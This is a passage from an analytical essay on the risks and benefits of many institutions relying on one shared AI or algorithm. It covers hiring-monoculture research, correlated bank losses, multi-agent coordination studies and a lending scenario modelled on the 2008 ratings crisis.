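The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' combined result is about 4% worse. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which an overall gain becomes a loss. But under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm has no effect, or a firm even benefits from using the same one as its competitor.

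### The case for a shared algorithm

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of shared algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) answers three objections to monoculture, comparing it with "polyculture", where different decision-makers use different algorithms. The paper mostly discusses hiring.

Critics object that monoculture excludes people, because an applicant the algorithm rejects at one firm will be rejected at every firm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people go without one. The runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next, because the winner is no longer available. Under polyculture, a good candidate whom every firm ranks second may also get no job if each firm has a different favourite. Monoculture may also make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one algorithm to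 examine.

This reply changes how to interpret Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, which counted interviews rather than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an interview is often of little benefit to someone who isn't hired.

Another objection is that monoculture gives applicants too little control over their prospects, because they might have no way to improve a bad score, or too much, because they might all learn to game the one algorithm that matters. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications. They add that polyculture rewards people with the means to send many applications, and that applicants can benefit from gaming one firm's algorithm even if other firms use different ones. They conclude that this objection favours neither system. The history of ratings gives more support to the worry about gaming, because bankers could test their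 deals on the agencies' software before asking for a rating.

The last objection is that several independent judges know more between them than one judge does. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate judges also share errors, and that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. They cite a result that when firms choose their own methods, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. That bound still allows a large loss, though Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller in most cases.

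A single algorithm could also combine the estimates of all the separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this "ensemble" chose the best workers. Polyculture came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further behind. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building an ensemble may be impractical, since someone would still have to collect every separate judgment.

Hedden and Raghavan find one version of the information objection perhaps the most compelling. If everyone learns from the same record, an option that does badly at first by chance may never be tried again. A lender's first few loans to a new kind of business might fail by chance, and a shared model might then lead every bank to avoid such businesses. They prove that, in a simple model over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to miss the better of two options than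 people in separate groups. They reply to the objection that large platforms already experiment on purpose, and that differences between users produce some experimentation anyway.

Hedden and Raghavan's defence works best where one decision-maker's choice removes an option for the others, as in hiring. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury can give its prize to the same actor. Mortgage securities were more like the awards, because hundreds of institutions could buy similar AAA tranches and nothing forced later buyers to look for something different. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

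### When fewer mistakes cost more

Average accuracy also leaves out the extra harm that mistakes can do when many people make them at once. Suppose twenty banks are judging a type of security. With their own analysts, each bank is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others. With a shared AI, all twenty are wrong together 10% of the time. The AI reduces the average number of mistaken banks from three to two, so if each mistake costs $1 million, it saves $1 million on average.

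Now suppose that mistaken banks have to sell, and each sale lowers the price for all of them. If one bank is mistaken, it loses $1 million, but if twenty are, they lose $20 million each, or $400 million together. The average total loss is then $40 million with the shared AI and $11.55 million with separate analysts. With separate analysts, the chance that ten or more banks are wrong together is about 1 in 4,000.

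In this example, the AI would have to be wrong less than 3% of the time to be the less harmful choice. Whether a good shared adviser is worse than many weaker ones therefore depends on how quickly the damage grows as more users make the same mistake. If an AI helps twenty unconnected charities word their letters, a shared error does little extra harm, so they should use the best model.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each

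When people compete for something limited, a single adviser can have another advantage, because it knows what everyone wants. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios. The users were researchers sharing a computing budget, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, programmers sharing a queue for releasing software, or groups sharing an order or a booking. Either one AI agent served everyone, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others.

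The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5. The budget and queue figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figure is the share of urgent cases in which the agents booked the patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% |
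| Software queue | 92% | 81% |

In the shared orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Each task was easy enough for the models, so the failures came mostly from poor coordination. In large teams sharing a computing budget, many agents never acted at all. In shared orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading another user's request. Better organization closed the gap between teams and a single agent in several settings. With stricter booking instructions, the separate Opus 5 agents at the clinic succeeded in 95% of cases, more than the single agent. In the budget task, teams of four or eight did better than the single agent when a lead agent set priorities.

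The agents in each team ran on the same model, so *Worse Together* compares one agent with several copies of it, not with several independent sources of judgment. It is evidence for coordination, but it does not show that users with independent advisers would do worse.

Copies of a model that act separately can be neither independent nor coordinated. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 agents running on a GPT model each chose between two roads. When a routing tip included a one-sentence warning that others might follow it, nearly all the agents took the same road. The warning raised their average journey from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people who got the same tip and warning stayed near an even split.

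A single planner could have divided the agents between the roads, and people with different habits divided themselves. The agents had neither a planner nor different habits. Agents from two other model families also shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

### When the ratings precedent would apply in full

The pattern of 2008 would repeat itself fully only if all of these conditions held for the same kind of decision:

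- Law, contracts or professional custom make institutions use the AI's verdict even when they doubt it.
- The AI makes large mistakes, and competing models make the same ones.
- Neither the users nor their supervisors have independent judgment that they act on.
- People who benefit from a favourable verdict can influence it.
- Users make large commitments because of the verdict and have few reserves, so that losses grow faster than the number of mistaken users.
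- A correction reaches them all at once and forces them to act.

Lending could come to meet all six. Suppose regulators let banks set their capital requirements by one model's grades for company loans. Borrowers learn which phrases in an application raise the grade, and banks stop employing people who can assess a loan without the model. Loan contracts begin to require collateral when a grade falls. The supplier then discovers that the model has underestimated a risk that many of the loans share, and releases an update that lowers the grades of thousands of loans overnight.

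AI advice at present mainly lacks a legal requirement to use it and contracts with terms triggered by a model's grade. Regulators and companies could add both without any advance in AI, and might do so because a common standard is convenient. They could also use the model without such triggers. A bank with enough cash and capital could survive a sudden correction of its AI's advice, as MBIA survived its downgrade.

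Moral and policy advice is unlikely to meet the last two conditions, because few people borrow money against an ethical judgment or have to sell assets when it changes. A shared error there would probably not cause a sudden crisis. It could also last much longer, since no missed payments or falling prices would reveal it.
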